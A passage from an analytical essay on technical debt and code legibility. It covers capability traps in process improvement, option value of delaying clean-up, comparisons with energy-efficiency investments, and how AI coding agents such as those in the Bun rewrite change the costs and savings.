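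This team is fragile because a target of 80 leaves barely enough time for improvement. If its usual target were 75, it would recover without help from two months at 90, but not from three.

Recovery also reduces output at first. Suppose the manager recognizes the problem at the start of month 10 and reserves 40 days a month for improvement. Output immediately drops to 45 units, compared with 75.5 if nothing had changed. For five months, the team produces less than it would have without the repair. In month 15 it can produce 80 units again, compared with 58 otherwise. By the end of month 18 it has made up all the lost output.

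A manager who reviewed the effort after two months would see only the drop. Repenning and Sterman found that such managers often decide the method doesn't work, abandon it and try another, which fails in the same way.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Repenning and Sterman argue that experience often teaches managers to press harder instead of avoiding the trap. In their example, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each person and assumes that people are slacking. Under pressure, people give up two hours of breaks and web browsing and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that there were six hours of slack, three times the true amount.

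When output falls months later, the manager remembers that pressure worked last time. People tend to look for causes close to an event and to blame a person's character more readily than circumstances. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error, because the manager's mistaken belief leads to actions that seem to confirm it.

Employees add to the confusion by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company had a weekly progress meeting they called the "liars' club", where each overstated their progress, hoping that someone else's problems would come out first. Managers who discover the shortcuts have a new reason to distrust their staff, so they monitor them more closely, which takes up more time.

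People also get little credit for preventing problems, as suggested by the title of the 2001 paper, which quotes an engineer at a car company. Everyone can see the problem when a developer repairs a crashed system overnight, but if another developer's tests prevent a crash, nobody knows it would have happened. To reward that second developer fairly, a manager would have to estimate what would have gone wrong without the tests.

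Over time, pressure for output can affect who runs the company. Repenning and Sterman report that most organizations reward last-minute rescues more than the work that would have made them unnecessary. One project leader told them he had earned his position through such rescues. People promoted this way then tend to favour others like themselves. The evidence comes from interviews, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

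### Two programmes under one executive

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compared two improvement programmes that the same executive led in the electronics division of a US car maker. One succeeded and the other largely failed.

The successful programme aimed to make products faster. Supervisors had kept every machine busy and accumulated large stocks of half-finished parts in case a machine broke down. The executive traced one product and found that it took 18 days to make, but workers were adding value to it for only 0.5% of that time. Plants began to measure and reduce the waiting. Between 1988 and 1995, average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one. Reducing the stocks of parts freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of the five new factories it had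 planned, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

The executive then tried to improve product development, asking for a 50% increase in output within two years. Engineers were supposed to document their designs, including software, and put them in a shared library so later projects could reuse them. They had to learn the new process while doing all their usual work, and the library was almost empty when the first projects needed it. An engineering manager said that engineers who skipped the documentation finished their own projects more efficiently but left nothing for others to reuse. None of the engineers interviewed thought the programme had made a real difference to their job, and senior managers blamed a lack of discipline.

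Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes mainly to delay. Production never took more than a month, so the factories saw results quickly and could put the time they saved into further improvement. Development projects took more than three years, too long for the programme to relieve the pressure on the engineers. They therefore predict that the trap is most likely when improvement takes a long time to pay off, many other things change in the meantime, and people have no spare time.

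The comparison covers only two programmes in one division and relies largely on what 56 people remembered afterwards. The development programme also had practical problems, such as computers too weak to run the new design software, which might have made it fail anyway.

### Preparing for the bad months

Some organizations have escaped the trap by warning people that results would get worse first. In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment was available 10 to 15% less. Mechanics spent so much time fixing breakdowns that they had little left to prevent them. A team at the company built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game where players who invested in planned maintenance saw costs rise before they fell.

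Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The company did not assign plants to the programme at random, so some of the difference may reflect better management at the plants that joined.

A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but managers had already seen this happen in the game and continued. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

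One team at the refinery also stopped the wasteful burning of butane. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year, so it paid for itself in just over a day. Its members had known about the problem, and how to solve it, for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to the staff's belief that they had no time for improvement and could make no difference. Discounting can't explain it, just as it couldn't explain why factories refused energy projects that would have paid back within days.

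Even a rich and patient organization can underinvest in improvement. Lyneis and Sterman (2016), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, studied energy efficiency at a large research university. The university had a big endowment, a long time horizon and a social mission, but had failed to carry out many programmes that would have helped both the environment and its finances. Using fieldwork, statistics and a simulation, they concluded that poor performance was preventing the university from making the investments that would have improved that performance. A small or brief effort would not break this cycle, because the investment has to continue until the savings can pay for more improvement.

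### From machines to software

Most tests of the theory involve physical equipment, as Landry and Sterman acknowledge. Unlike a pump, software does not wear out through use. It becomes harder to work with when people change it carelessly, when the people who understood it leave, or when the systems around it change. A team could therefore neglect a stable module for years with little harm. Confusing code is also less noticeable than a breakdown, so a software team may take longer to realize that it is in the trap.

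The closest evidence comes from Rahmandad's *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, which describes two products at a large IT company, called Alpha and Beta. Alpha, with about 150 staff, had once led its market but then suffered two years of long delays and poor quality. Beta, with just over 80, consistently released good software on time, apart from two releases that had to wait for a related product. Under pressure, Alpha's developers had little time for detailed requirements or code reviews. These steps were easy to skip because managers could hardly see the quality of work in progress.

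Rahmandad used the interviews and company records to build a simulation. If e is the share of new features that contain errors and d is the share of those errors that testing catches:

Features released = staff × productivity × (1 − e × d)

In one of his illustrations, e is 0.4 and d is 0.9, so 64% of the work passes and the rest goes back to the developers. If pressure makes them 20% faster but raises e to 0.45, they release about 12% more. If it raises e to 0.6 instead, they release about 14% less, because they spend so much time redoing rejected work.

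The team in the simulation normally releases six features a month. When demand rises to ten a month for four months, the team catches up afterwards. When demand rises to 13 instead, errors and rework pile up until the team releases fewer than six a month, and it doesn't recover when demand returns to normal.

Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, describe how sensible managers can push a team past this point. Managers seek the best workload by adjusting it a little at a time. Each increase appears to succeed, because the extra features arrive before customers report the extra bugs. By the time the repairs compete with new work, the team has taken on too much. The paper also compares two software organizations, probably the same two, so it adds an explanation but not an independent test. Alpha and Beta also differed in size and kind of product, and a simulation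 based on their history can't prove that pressure caused Alpha's decline.

The danger is greater the longer illegible code takes to slow down the people who wrote it. If Fowler is right that this takes only weeks, a software team is more like the car maker's factories than its development projects. The team should notice the damage quickly and benefit soon after repairing it. Teams are more likely to fall into the trap when their shortcuts cause trouble a year later, or for someone else.

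### Setting time aside

A company can stop the cycle by reserving time for improvement that can't be reassigned to meet the next deadline. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme called Better Engineering, which Meta started in 2016. Its guideline is for teams to devote 20 to 30% of their engineering effort to improving code and tools. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, searched the labels and titles of code changes for words such as "refactor", "clean" and "remove", and found that about 14% of changes were for code improvement. An earlier study had put the figure at 4%. The 14% doesn't show whether teams follow the guideline, because it is a share of changes rather than hours.

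Only 4.3% of all changes mentioned Better Engineering, so developers seem to do most of this work on their own initiative. Meta also awards badges on engineers' internal profiles, including one for deleting at least 100,000 lines of code. The badges make some preventive work visible, though people can pursue a deletion badge for its own sake, just as they can a quality score. Mockus and colleagues did not measure the badges' effect.

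They measured the results of six months of planned clean-up in one part of the company, which involved more than 1,000 code changes. They compared work on the same files in the three months before and the three months after. The median time to write a change fell by 41 to 77%, depending on the kind of clean-up. The published proportions imply that the odds of a change causing an outage fell by about 58% after developers removed unused code and by about 36% after they simplified complicated code. The paper reports decreases of 90% and 55%, which don't match those proportions.

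The improvement in writing time is surprisingly large. In an earlier industry study that Mockus took part in, restructuring about 30,000 lines of code reduced the effort per change by only 11%. Like Google's debt programme, Meta's clean-up had no comparison group for these results. Developers also changed the files less often afterwards, so the remaining changes may have been easier. The paper reports the number of clean-up changes but not the days they took, so it can't show whether the work saved more time than it took.

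Setting aside regular time for improvement has advantages over an occasional clean-up week. In the example of the five-person team, one clean-up week every three months would provide 25 person-days of improvement, but the team needs 60 just to keep its code from getting worse. A clean-up also may not change habits. One Meta engineer split up a file that colleagues kept adding to, but they went on working as before.

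Reserved time also helps only if the executive accepts lower output. If the team had protected its 20 days during the rush, it would have produced 80 units a month instead of 90. The executive would have had to do without the other 30 units, move the deadline or pay for more developers.

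## When low spending on legibility is the right choice

An executive who won't give up 30 units of features for cleaner code may be right. The shared example includes only the wages for the ten extra days, but those days also delay the module. If the delay costs the organization more than 26 days' wages in lost sales, writing the cleaner code loses money even over the full three years.

A stronger form of the objection is that people who call for cleaner code mostly work on systems that have lasted, so they see years of upkeep and seldom think of the projects that ended before anyone had to change them. They may also overestimate the savings and leave out some of the costs. A manager who knows that a project may be cancelled, or that a customer will pay for early delivery, has good reasons to spend very little on legibility. An outsider could not tell this manager from a careless one. If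 most managers are in this position, organizations do not generally underinvest in legibility.

### Waiting to see whether the system survives

Suppose nobody knows whether the system that contains the module will last beyond its first six months. Ten days of work now would save six days in that half-year, and another 30 if the system survives. The organization could instead leave the module as it is and improve it after six months, but only if the system is still in use. The later work, or retrofit, would cost 15 days, because the author would have to relearn the code and untangle whatever colleagues had built on it. If p is the chance of survival, the expected gains in days are:

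Investing now = −10 + 6 + 30p

Waiting = p × (30 − 15)

| Chance that the system survives | Gain from investing now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 27% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 26.0 | 15.0 |

At a 20% chance of survival, investing now has a positive expected value, so an organization using a simple net present value calculation would invest. Waiting is still better, because the organization then pays for the retrofit only if the module survives. Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting. It outweighs the retrofit's higher cost as long as the chance of survival is below 4/15, or about 27%.

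Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, derive a general rule of this kind for new ventures. It is a working paper with a model and no data. Leaving out discounting, a quick and untidy build is the better choice when:

Extra cost of a sound build > p × D + (1 − p) × ΔΠ

Here D is the work needed to fix the code later, and ΔΠ is how much more of the sound build the venture could reuse if its first idea failed. In the shared example, the extra work is four days (ten, less the six saved in the first half-year), D is 15 days and ΔΠ is zero, which gives the same 27%.

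The last term matters because a failed product often leads to another that uses some of the same code. At a 20% chance of survival, investing now becomes the better choice if the clear module would save 1.25 more days in the next project than the unclear one. If the difference is four days, investing now is better however unlikely the first system is to survive. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari therefore limit the case for quick code to experiments whose failure would end that line of work.

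With the other figures unchanged, the break-even survival chance is 4 divided by the number of days the retrofit takes. An eight-day retrofit, which better AI models might make possible, would raise the break-even chance to 50%. A 25-day retrofit would lower it to 16%, so investing now would be the better choice at a 20% chance of survival. A retrofit can grow in this way when other developers build on a confusing module. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call such debt contagious, although their model treats the growth of debt as fixed in advance.

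They also exclude shortcuts that can do harm while the experiment is still running, such as missing backups or an unrepaired security hole. Their test is whether a shortcut would already have done any harm if the venture ended tomorrow. By that test, the six days that unclear code wastes in the first half-year count as harm from waiting, and the loss could be larger. If Fowler is right that poor code slows a team within weeks, the team might recover the ten days before anyone knew whether the system would survive, and there would be no reason to wait.

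### How often code dies first

Start-ups backed by venture capital often fail. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined US start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss to their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of the total returns.

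Experienced investors could not tell in advance which firms these would be. At one successful venture capital firm, the correlation between the partners' first scores and eventual returns was only 0.1. A founder is unlikely to be much better at predicting which early code will be worth keeping.

Kerr and colleagues use an example to explain why a cheap first test is valuable. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. A test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10% and make it worth $890 on average after costs. The investor can drop the project after a bad result, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $89. The first version of a piece of software can serve as such a test, and writing careful design notes could push its cost above the limit.

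Even so, if 55% of these firms ended at a loss, 45% did not, which is well above the 27% in the shared example. The comparison is rough because a buyer may keep the code of a firm sold at a loss, and a successful firm may have thrown away its first version. An experiment inside a firm can also be much less likely to last than the firm.

Open-source projects give a more direct measure because anyone can see when their code stops changing. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) followed about 18,000 scientific projects and counted a project as abandoned after six months without a change. Over a 15-year window, code written for a specific publication lasted 3.94 years on average, while general scientific infrastructure lasted 7.44 years. Some of the "abandoned" programs were probably finished and still in use, but legibility saves little maintenance work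 on a program that nobody changes.

*Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites two studies of how often software projects are abandoned. Ait and colleagues found that more than half of 1,127 projects became inactive within four years, while Miller and colleagues found that developers abandoned only 15% of widely used JavaScript packages within six years. An organization that expects a module to be widely used therefore has much less reason to delay spending on legibility.

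Waiting is useful only if it reveals which code will last, and there is some evidence that it does. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) found that the survival rate of projects that had made a major release levelled off at around 65% after ten years, while the rate for other projects ended below 20%. Part of this difference arises because a project has to survive for a while before it can make a major release.

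Most of these averages are longer than the three years in the shared example, so they support neglecting only code that is new and unproven. Code can also stay in use after the people who wrote it leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects lost their core developers, and that 128 of those were taken over by new developers, who had to understand code they hadn't written.

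### Start-ups that take on debt deliberately

Some founders reason much as the option model recommends. Besker, Martini and colleagues interviewed 16 people at seven start-ups in Sweden and New Zealand for *Embracing Technical Debt, from a Startup Company Perspective* (2018). All seven firms had built up significant technical debt before their first sale. At one, an interviewee estimated that shortcuts had cut the cost of the first version to 10% of what the whole product would otherwise have cost, so the firm would have saved the other 90% if the product had failed. At another, an interviewee thought it would be silly to avoid debt before proving that people would pay for the product.

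The firms also tended to repair their code when legibility became more valuable. While a team stayed the same size, its developers knew the code's oddities and saw little need to remove them. Before hiring, they often tidied the code so that newcomers could learn it faster and wouldn't copy its faults. Five of the seven firms had already done a large restructuring or redesign, and the other two planned one.

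One founder's firm hired senior developers who were used to thorough testing, and an interviewee thought they had perhaps built more than the firm needed. With more knowledge, the firm would probably have taken on technical debt earlier. A practitioners' guide, *Scaling ML Products At Startups* (2023), also says that aiming for no debt at all is generally imprudent, and advises firms to repay the most expensive debt first.

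But not all the technical debt in these firms was a sensible risk. Two of them paid outside consultants to write the first version, and their own developers later replaced most of it, which caused long delays and extra expense. An interviewee at one firm said the consultants had done what the contract required with as little effort as possible. Here again, the people who wrote the code didn't have to maintain it, and the founders' uncertainty about the market doesn't justify the resulting debt.

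Besker and colleagues chose the firms for convenience, and the interviewees were judging their own decisions. They did not interview firms that had already failed because of their technical debt, which might have given a different view. Two larger bodies of work that Besker and colleagues summarize are consistent with the general picture. Giardino and colleagues describe start-ups that gain speed by ignoring documentation and structure, knowing they may never have to deal with the debt. Klotins and colleagues found that debt peaks when a start-up is growing and more people need to understand the code.

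### Savings that engineers predicted

Uncertainty about survival can justify delay even when advocates have estimated the savings correctly, but the estimates may also be wrong. Economists have studied this second possibility most closely in energy efficiency, where engineers have long claimed that households and firms ignore profitable improvements. In 2009 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that investing $520 billion by 2020 could save the United States more than $1.2 trillion. The energy-efficiency gap is the difference between the investment that would minimize costs and the investment people make.

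Allcott and Greenstone reviewed the evidence in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (2012) and concluded that the gap was much smaller than the engineers claimed. They found that some consumers were poorly informed and that obstacles to investment raised energy use in various settings. But the engineers' estimates usually left out disruption and staff time, and sometimes overstated the energy saved. The people who had made an improvement were also often those who would gain most from it, so their results were weak evidence of what everyone else would gain.

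Home insulation shows how much an investment's estimated return depends on how long it is assumed to last. Allcott and Greenstone cite evaluations in which improving a home cost $2,600 on average and saved about $260 a year. The household only gets its money back if the improvements last ten years, but earns 7.8% a year if they last 20. The calculation leaves out the time the household spends on inspections and paperwork, and the comfort of a less draughty house.

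*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) describes an experiment that tested the predictions on about 30,000 low-income households in Michigan. All were likely to qualify for a federal programme that pays for insulation, new furnaces and similar work. The researchers chose about a quarter of the households at random and helped them to apply. About 6% of this group took part, compared with less than 1% of the rest, which made it possible to separate the effect of the work from differences between the households.

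For the households that took part because of this help, the work cost $4,585 on average and saved $233 a year. Over 16 years, at a discount rate of 6%, those savings were worth about $2,350, compared with the $9,810 the programme's engineers had predicted. The homes saved about 30% of the predicted energy. A household that paid for the work itself would have lost 2.3% a year, and the return to society was even lower, at −7.8%, even counting the benefit of less pollution. Fowlie and colleagues found no significant evidence that people had used the savings to keep their homes warmer.

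A poor return on the $4,585 investment can't explain why households turned down the work, because it was free to them and worth $233 a year. Nearly 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls raised participation by only about five percentage points. Households may have wanted to avoid the paperwork and disruption, distrusted the offer, or simply made a mistake.

*Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) examines the causes of a similar shortfall in Illinois. Errors in the engineers' model, mainly about wall insulation, explained up to 41% of it, and differences in the quality of the builders' work explained 43%. Greater use of heating and other services explained only 6%.

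The size of the gap is still disputed. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which promotes such investments, replied to Allcott and Greenstone in *Is There an Efficiency Gap?* that a broader look at the data doesn't support the claim that the gap is small. The Michigan results also come from one programme for poor households, and investments in offices or factories could do better.

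### Applying the lesson to code

Claims about code quality have many of the same weaknesses. The 36 days saved in the shared example are a prediction, like the engineers' $9,810. If an organization realized only 30% of that saving, as in Michigan, it would save 10.8 days and barely recover the ten it invested. At a discount rate of 10%, it would make a small loss. Nothing suggests that software falls short by exactly this much, but an error of a size found elsewhere could remove the whole gain.

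Neither the surveys of lost time nor the comparisons of code scores measured what a clean-up would save. A saving measured on one piece of code may not apply to others, because teams tend to clean up their worst code first. Meta's large savings in the time spent writing code may therefore be a poor guide to the return on an ordinary module, just as the savings of the households keenest to buy insulation don't reliably predict what others would save.

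The Illinois results suggest a further problem, that ten days of work on legibility can be done badly. Tests may check trivial details, and notes may describe what the code does without giving the reasons. Estimates can also be too low. A clear module might prevent an outage or help the organization hire, and a count of upkeep days would miss both.

If legibility actually saves less than it costs, it doesn't pay over that software's lifetime, and low spending on it needs no further explanation. The option argument is different because it is only about when to spend on legibility, given that the spending would pay off.

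### Telling a mistake from a sound choice

Allcott and Greenstone warn that nobody can call a choice mistaken without observing everything the person was trying to achieve. The same limit applies to defending the choice, because a defender can always suppose that some hidden drawback made neglecting legibility worthwhile, and no observation could refute that. A more useful approach is to look for cases where sound and mistaken neglect would lead to different results.

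Developers' regret about not investing in legibility is easy to find, but it is also easy to misread as evidence that the decision was wrong. Suppose five teams each correctly put off the investment because their system has only a 20% chance of surviving. On average, four of the systems don't survive, and each of those teams saves four days by not having invested. The fifth system survives, and its team loses 11 days compared with investing at the start. The organization is five days ahead in total, but a survey of people who maintain live systems would find regret everywhere because it would reach only the fifth team.

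A fair survey would include cancelled projects and compare each project's outcome with what its team expected when it took the shortcut. Google's survey question about deliberate debt is a start. Teams can also regret spending too much on legibility, as the start-up with the thorough senior developers shows.

Timing is better evidence of why a team left a module unclear. If the reason was uncertainty, the team should clarify the module once the system has proved itself. At the end of month six in the shared example, the retrofit takes 15 days and saves 30, and a team that still leaves the module alone can't justify this by the risk of cancellation. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari predict a burst of restructuring when a product finds its market. They have not yet tested this prediction, but the seven start-ups' behaviour roughly fits it.

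The established organizations that Ernst and colleagues surveyed fit it less well, since many of the architectural decisions that troubled their staff were years old. But old debt isn't always worth repaying. After month 21 in the example, fewer than 15 months of savings remain, so the team should leave the module as it is, even if they should have repaired it earlier.

Some neglect is hard to defend on any assumption about risk. For example, the refinery team that kept wasting butane for eight years faced almost no uncertainty. But in that case people could measure the saving in dollars.

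A change in ownership rules can also test whether a company was spending too little on legibility. If the company makes programmers maintain the modules they write, and the total time spent on writing and maintenance then falls, it was losing money under the old rule. Clearer code alone wouldn't show this, because the programmers might now be spending too much time on it. Vogels's account of Amazon's rule gives no figures for total costs, and Du Pont changed its maintenance methods rather than who owned the work, so neither case provides this test.

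The most direct comparison is between decisions about identical code made under different incentives. If the organization faces the same risks and savings, the sound decision should be the same whoever makes it. Studies of rented and owner-occupied homes come close to this comparison and find a real but small difference. Basten and colleagues' experiments with students suggest that incentives affect shortcuts, but they don't show how many shortcuts would have been right.

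A large company could run both tests at once. It could choose at random which programmers would maintain their modules for a year and which would hand them over on release, and tell them before they started. It would then record every hour spent on each module, including modules it later scrapped. If the programmers who kept their modules wrote clearer code and the company spent fewer hours in total on those modules, the other programmers' neglect of legibility would have been a mistake for the company, though reasonable for them. If the total hours were the same or higher, advocates of legibility would have to explain why clearer code hadn't saved time.

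## How AI authorship changes the costs and the savings

At some companies, AI agents now write much of the code and do some of the maintenance. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that attributed about 90% of its code changes to AI by April 2026. Agents change what legible code costs to write, how long the organization keeps it, who maintains it, and what the author gains from it.

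### The shared example with agents

If AI makes code easy to replace, organizations may replace it sooner. Suppose the organization has a one-in-eight chance of scrapping the module in any month, so the module lasts about eight months on average. The formula for authors who might leave also works for modules that might be scrapped. It gives an expected saving of 6.9 days instead of 36, which is less than the ten days of work required.

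AI can also do much of the work that makes code legible. If it cuts that work from ten person-days to two, the work again saves more time than it takes. But agents may then take over 80% of the upkeep. If names, notes and structure meant for people don't help agents, legibility saves time only on the remaining 20%, and the work takes slightly more time than it saves. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

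| Assumption added | Cost in days | Expected saving in days | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| The module lasts eight months on average | 10 | 6.9 | −3.1 |
| AI reduces the cost to two days | 2 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Agents do 80% of the upkeep and gain nothing from legibility | 2 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

All these numbers are invented, and the last result is fragile. The work would reach break-even if the module lasted about 11 months on average instead of eight, or if agents got about 11% of the benefit that people get from legible code.

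That second figure assumes that a day of an agent's work is worth as much as a day of a person's. If the agent's day costs only a tenth as much, maintenance is cheaper and there is less for legibility to save. The saving is then only 1.9 days, even if agents benefit from legibility as much as people do, so it still doesn't quite cover the two days of work.

The two-day figure is plausible for some kinds of work. *AI should help us produce better code*, by the programmer Simon Willison, lists jobs that are simple but slow, such as renaming a concept throughout a system, merging duplicate functions or splitting a file of several thousand lines. Developers can give these jobs to an agent and check the result later. Willison argues that clean-up now takes so little effort that developers can refuse to tolerate even minor faults. He is drawing on his own experience. Part of the ten days' work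 is also harder to hand over, because someone still has to explain the reasons for the design, and a colleague has to read the code if the organization wants a second person to understand it.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The best-known evidence on how much effort it takes to replace code comes from a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of the Zig code to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude at a time, with some translating the code and others looking for errors. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms.

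The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the AI port cost roughly a quarter as much. It saved a much larger share of the time than of the money.

Sumner, who made the estimate for doing the work by hand, works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Two months after Sumner merged the new code, Bun's latest numbered release still used the old code, but Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests many people were already using it.

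Bun was also unusually easy to port. Its tests make more than a million checks and are written in a third language, so they worked on the new code without changes. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for it with Claude, which wrote them down for other agents to follow. A project with few tests and no notes would have had no comparable way to check a million new lines. The port cost little partly because people had already done some of the work that makes software legible.

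The port also kept the old design. Sumner chose a nearly literal translation so that his team could still maintain the code, and he reports that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. He left most of the redesign for later. The port therefore shows the cost of translating a well-tested system, which may be much lower than the cost of untangling a confusing one.

In a comment that Willison (2026) reprinted, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto inferred that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. If he is right, individual lines of code may not last long, but Bun's tests and structure outlasted its Zig code. Legibility can keep saving time after a rewrite, so the eight-month life in the shared example may be too short even for code that agents replace often.

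### Leaving the clean-up to the next model

If rewriting code keeps getting cheaper, a team may do best to leave its code as it is for now. Charlie Graham, who built the first versions of two start-ups' products, made this argument in *Stop worrying about technical debt* in July 2026. He argues that technical debt used to last forever because something more urgent always came up, but now lasts only until the next AI model, often a few months. Whenever a new model comes out, he has it search his company's code for faults that older models missed. He advises founders to build quickly, learn what users want and let AI clean up the code afterwards.

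This adds a falling price to the earlier argument for waiting. Suppose a module will certainly survive, the clean-up costs C₀ days now and Cₘ days in m months, and a clean module saves s days a month. Waiting is better when:

C₀ − Cₘ > m × s

The left side is what the team saves by waiting for a better model, and the right side is what it loses by working with unclear code until then. Since the clean-up can't take less than zero time, waiting longer than the payback period, C₀/s, is never worthwhile, however good the new model is. That limit is ten months in the original example, and two months if the clean-up takes only two days.

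Suppose a new model arrives every three months and cuts the time clean-up takes by 40%, and that the team loses three days to the messy code during each three-month wait. A job that takes ten days now will take six with the next model, so waiting saves four days and loses three. Waiting for a second model would save another 2.4 days but lose three more. The team should therefore do the work when the first new model arrives, and putting it off again for each later model would be procrastination.

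When clean-up takes little work, there is also less reason to wait and see whether a system survives. In the earlier example, legible code saved six days in the first six months. If making the code legible takes only two days, the team recovers that time before anyone knows whether the system has a future. Graham's advice fits code that people rarely touch, or repairs that still take a lot of work.

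Graham's argument also depends on models recognizing what needs repair. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on large refactorings from open-source projects, which are changes to the structure of code that keep its behaviour the same. The agents did well with detailed instructions, but when told only which area to improve, they often failed to find the changes that human developers had chosen. Proposing a plan first brought their choices closer to the developers'. Choices that differ from the developers' aren't always worse, though, and the models tested were older than those Graham describes.

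*AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026) summarizes earlier research with a similar result. In that research, AI consistently made code shorter and less complex, but it sometimes introduced errors and, without special prompting, was poor at spotting what to restructure.

Graham's position is more cautious than his title suggests. He still recommends planning the architecture carefully, and he warns that neither people nor agents will be able to reason about code that becomes too tangled. So he and his critics disagree mainly about how much mess is safe.

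### How much agents gain from clear code

The programmer Mark Heath, who teaches a course on technical debt, argued in a March 2026 blog post that AI agents need clean code too. An agent usually finds the code it needs to change by searching for likely words, so inconsistent names lead to more searches. If developers have copied the same logic into several places, the agent may update some copies and miss others. Small modules with one purpose also let the agent read less, which costs less and keeps irrelevant text out of its working context.

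Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment supports the point about cost, but clean code reduced their agent's token use by only 7 to 8%. In the earlier example, clear code cut upkeep from three days a month to two, saving people a third of their time. An agent that saves 7.5% gets a little over a fifth of that benefit. This is enough to justify the two days of work if an agent's time costs as much as a person's, but not if it costs a tenth as much.

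Preventing errors could be worth more than saving tokens. In the refactoring experiment by Borg and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke programs less often than the medium-sized models did, but it too made fewer mistakes on healthier code. Stronger models may therefore need clean code less but still benefit from it. The experiment included too few files in very poor condition to test the worst code, where a clean-up would matter most.

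He, Agarwal and colleagues found a larger difference between old and new code. When developers at the company began using AI, they made about 44% more changes in code repositories created since 2022 and about 12% more in older ones, though the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the difference may have little to do with legibility. But if illegible code caused even part of the difference, tidying old code would help a company get more from AI, a benefit the shared example leaves out.

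### What a later model can't recover

Heath adds that agents need an explanation of the code's purpose as much as people do. A later model may be able to work out exactly what a module does. But if nobody wrote down the reason for an odd limit and the author has left, even a better model can't tell from the code whether the limit came from a customer's contract or a guess.

In the Bun port, Claude set one internal value to 64 and commented that it was a temporary stand-in. The value stayed in the code and reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded that limit. Without the comment, a later reader might have taken 64 for a deliberate choice. A team that postpones clean-up should therefore still record the reasons for its choices immediately, while someone knows them.

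People's understanding of the code can also fade while they wait. He, Agarwal and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership, and that relying on AI for a long time can erode their skills. A later clean-up could therefore cost more. Suppose 1.5 of the two days go to explaining the design and checking the agent's work. A better model could remove most of the other half-day, but if people need an extra day to relearn the module, the clean-up will still take more than two days.

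Code review normally helps keep more than one person familiar with each part of a system. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers couldn't keep up. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

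The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. An automated reviewer may find mistakes, but it doesn't leave a second person who knows the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people more than a general neglect of AI-written code.

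### Is AI-assisted code harder to maintain?

If AI already writes legible code, organizations may need to spend little more to get it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied this question with 151 participants, almost all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to 75 new participants, who extended them without AI.

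The new participants took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the code written without AI. Individual times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

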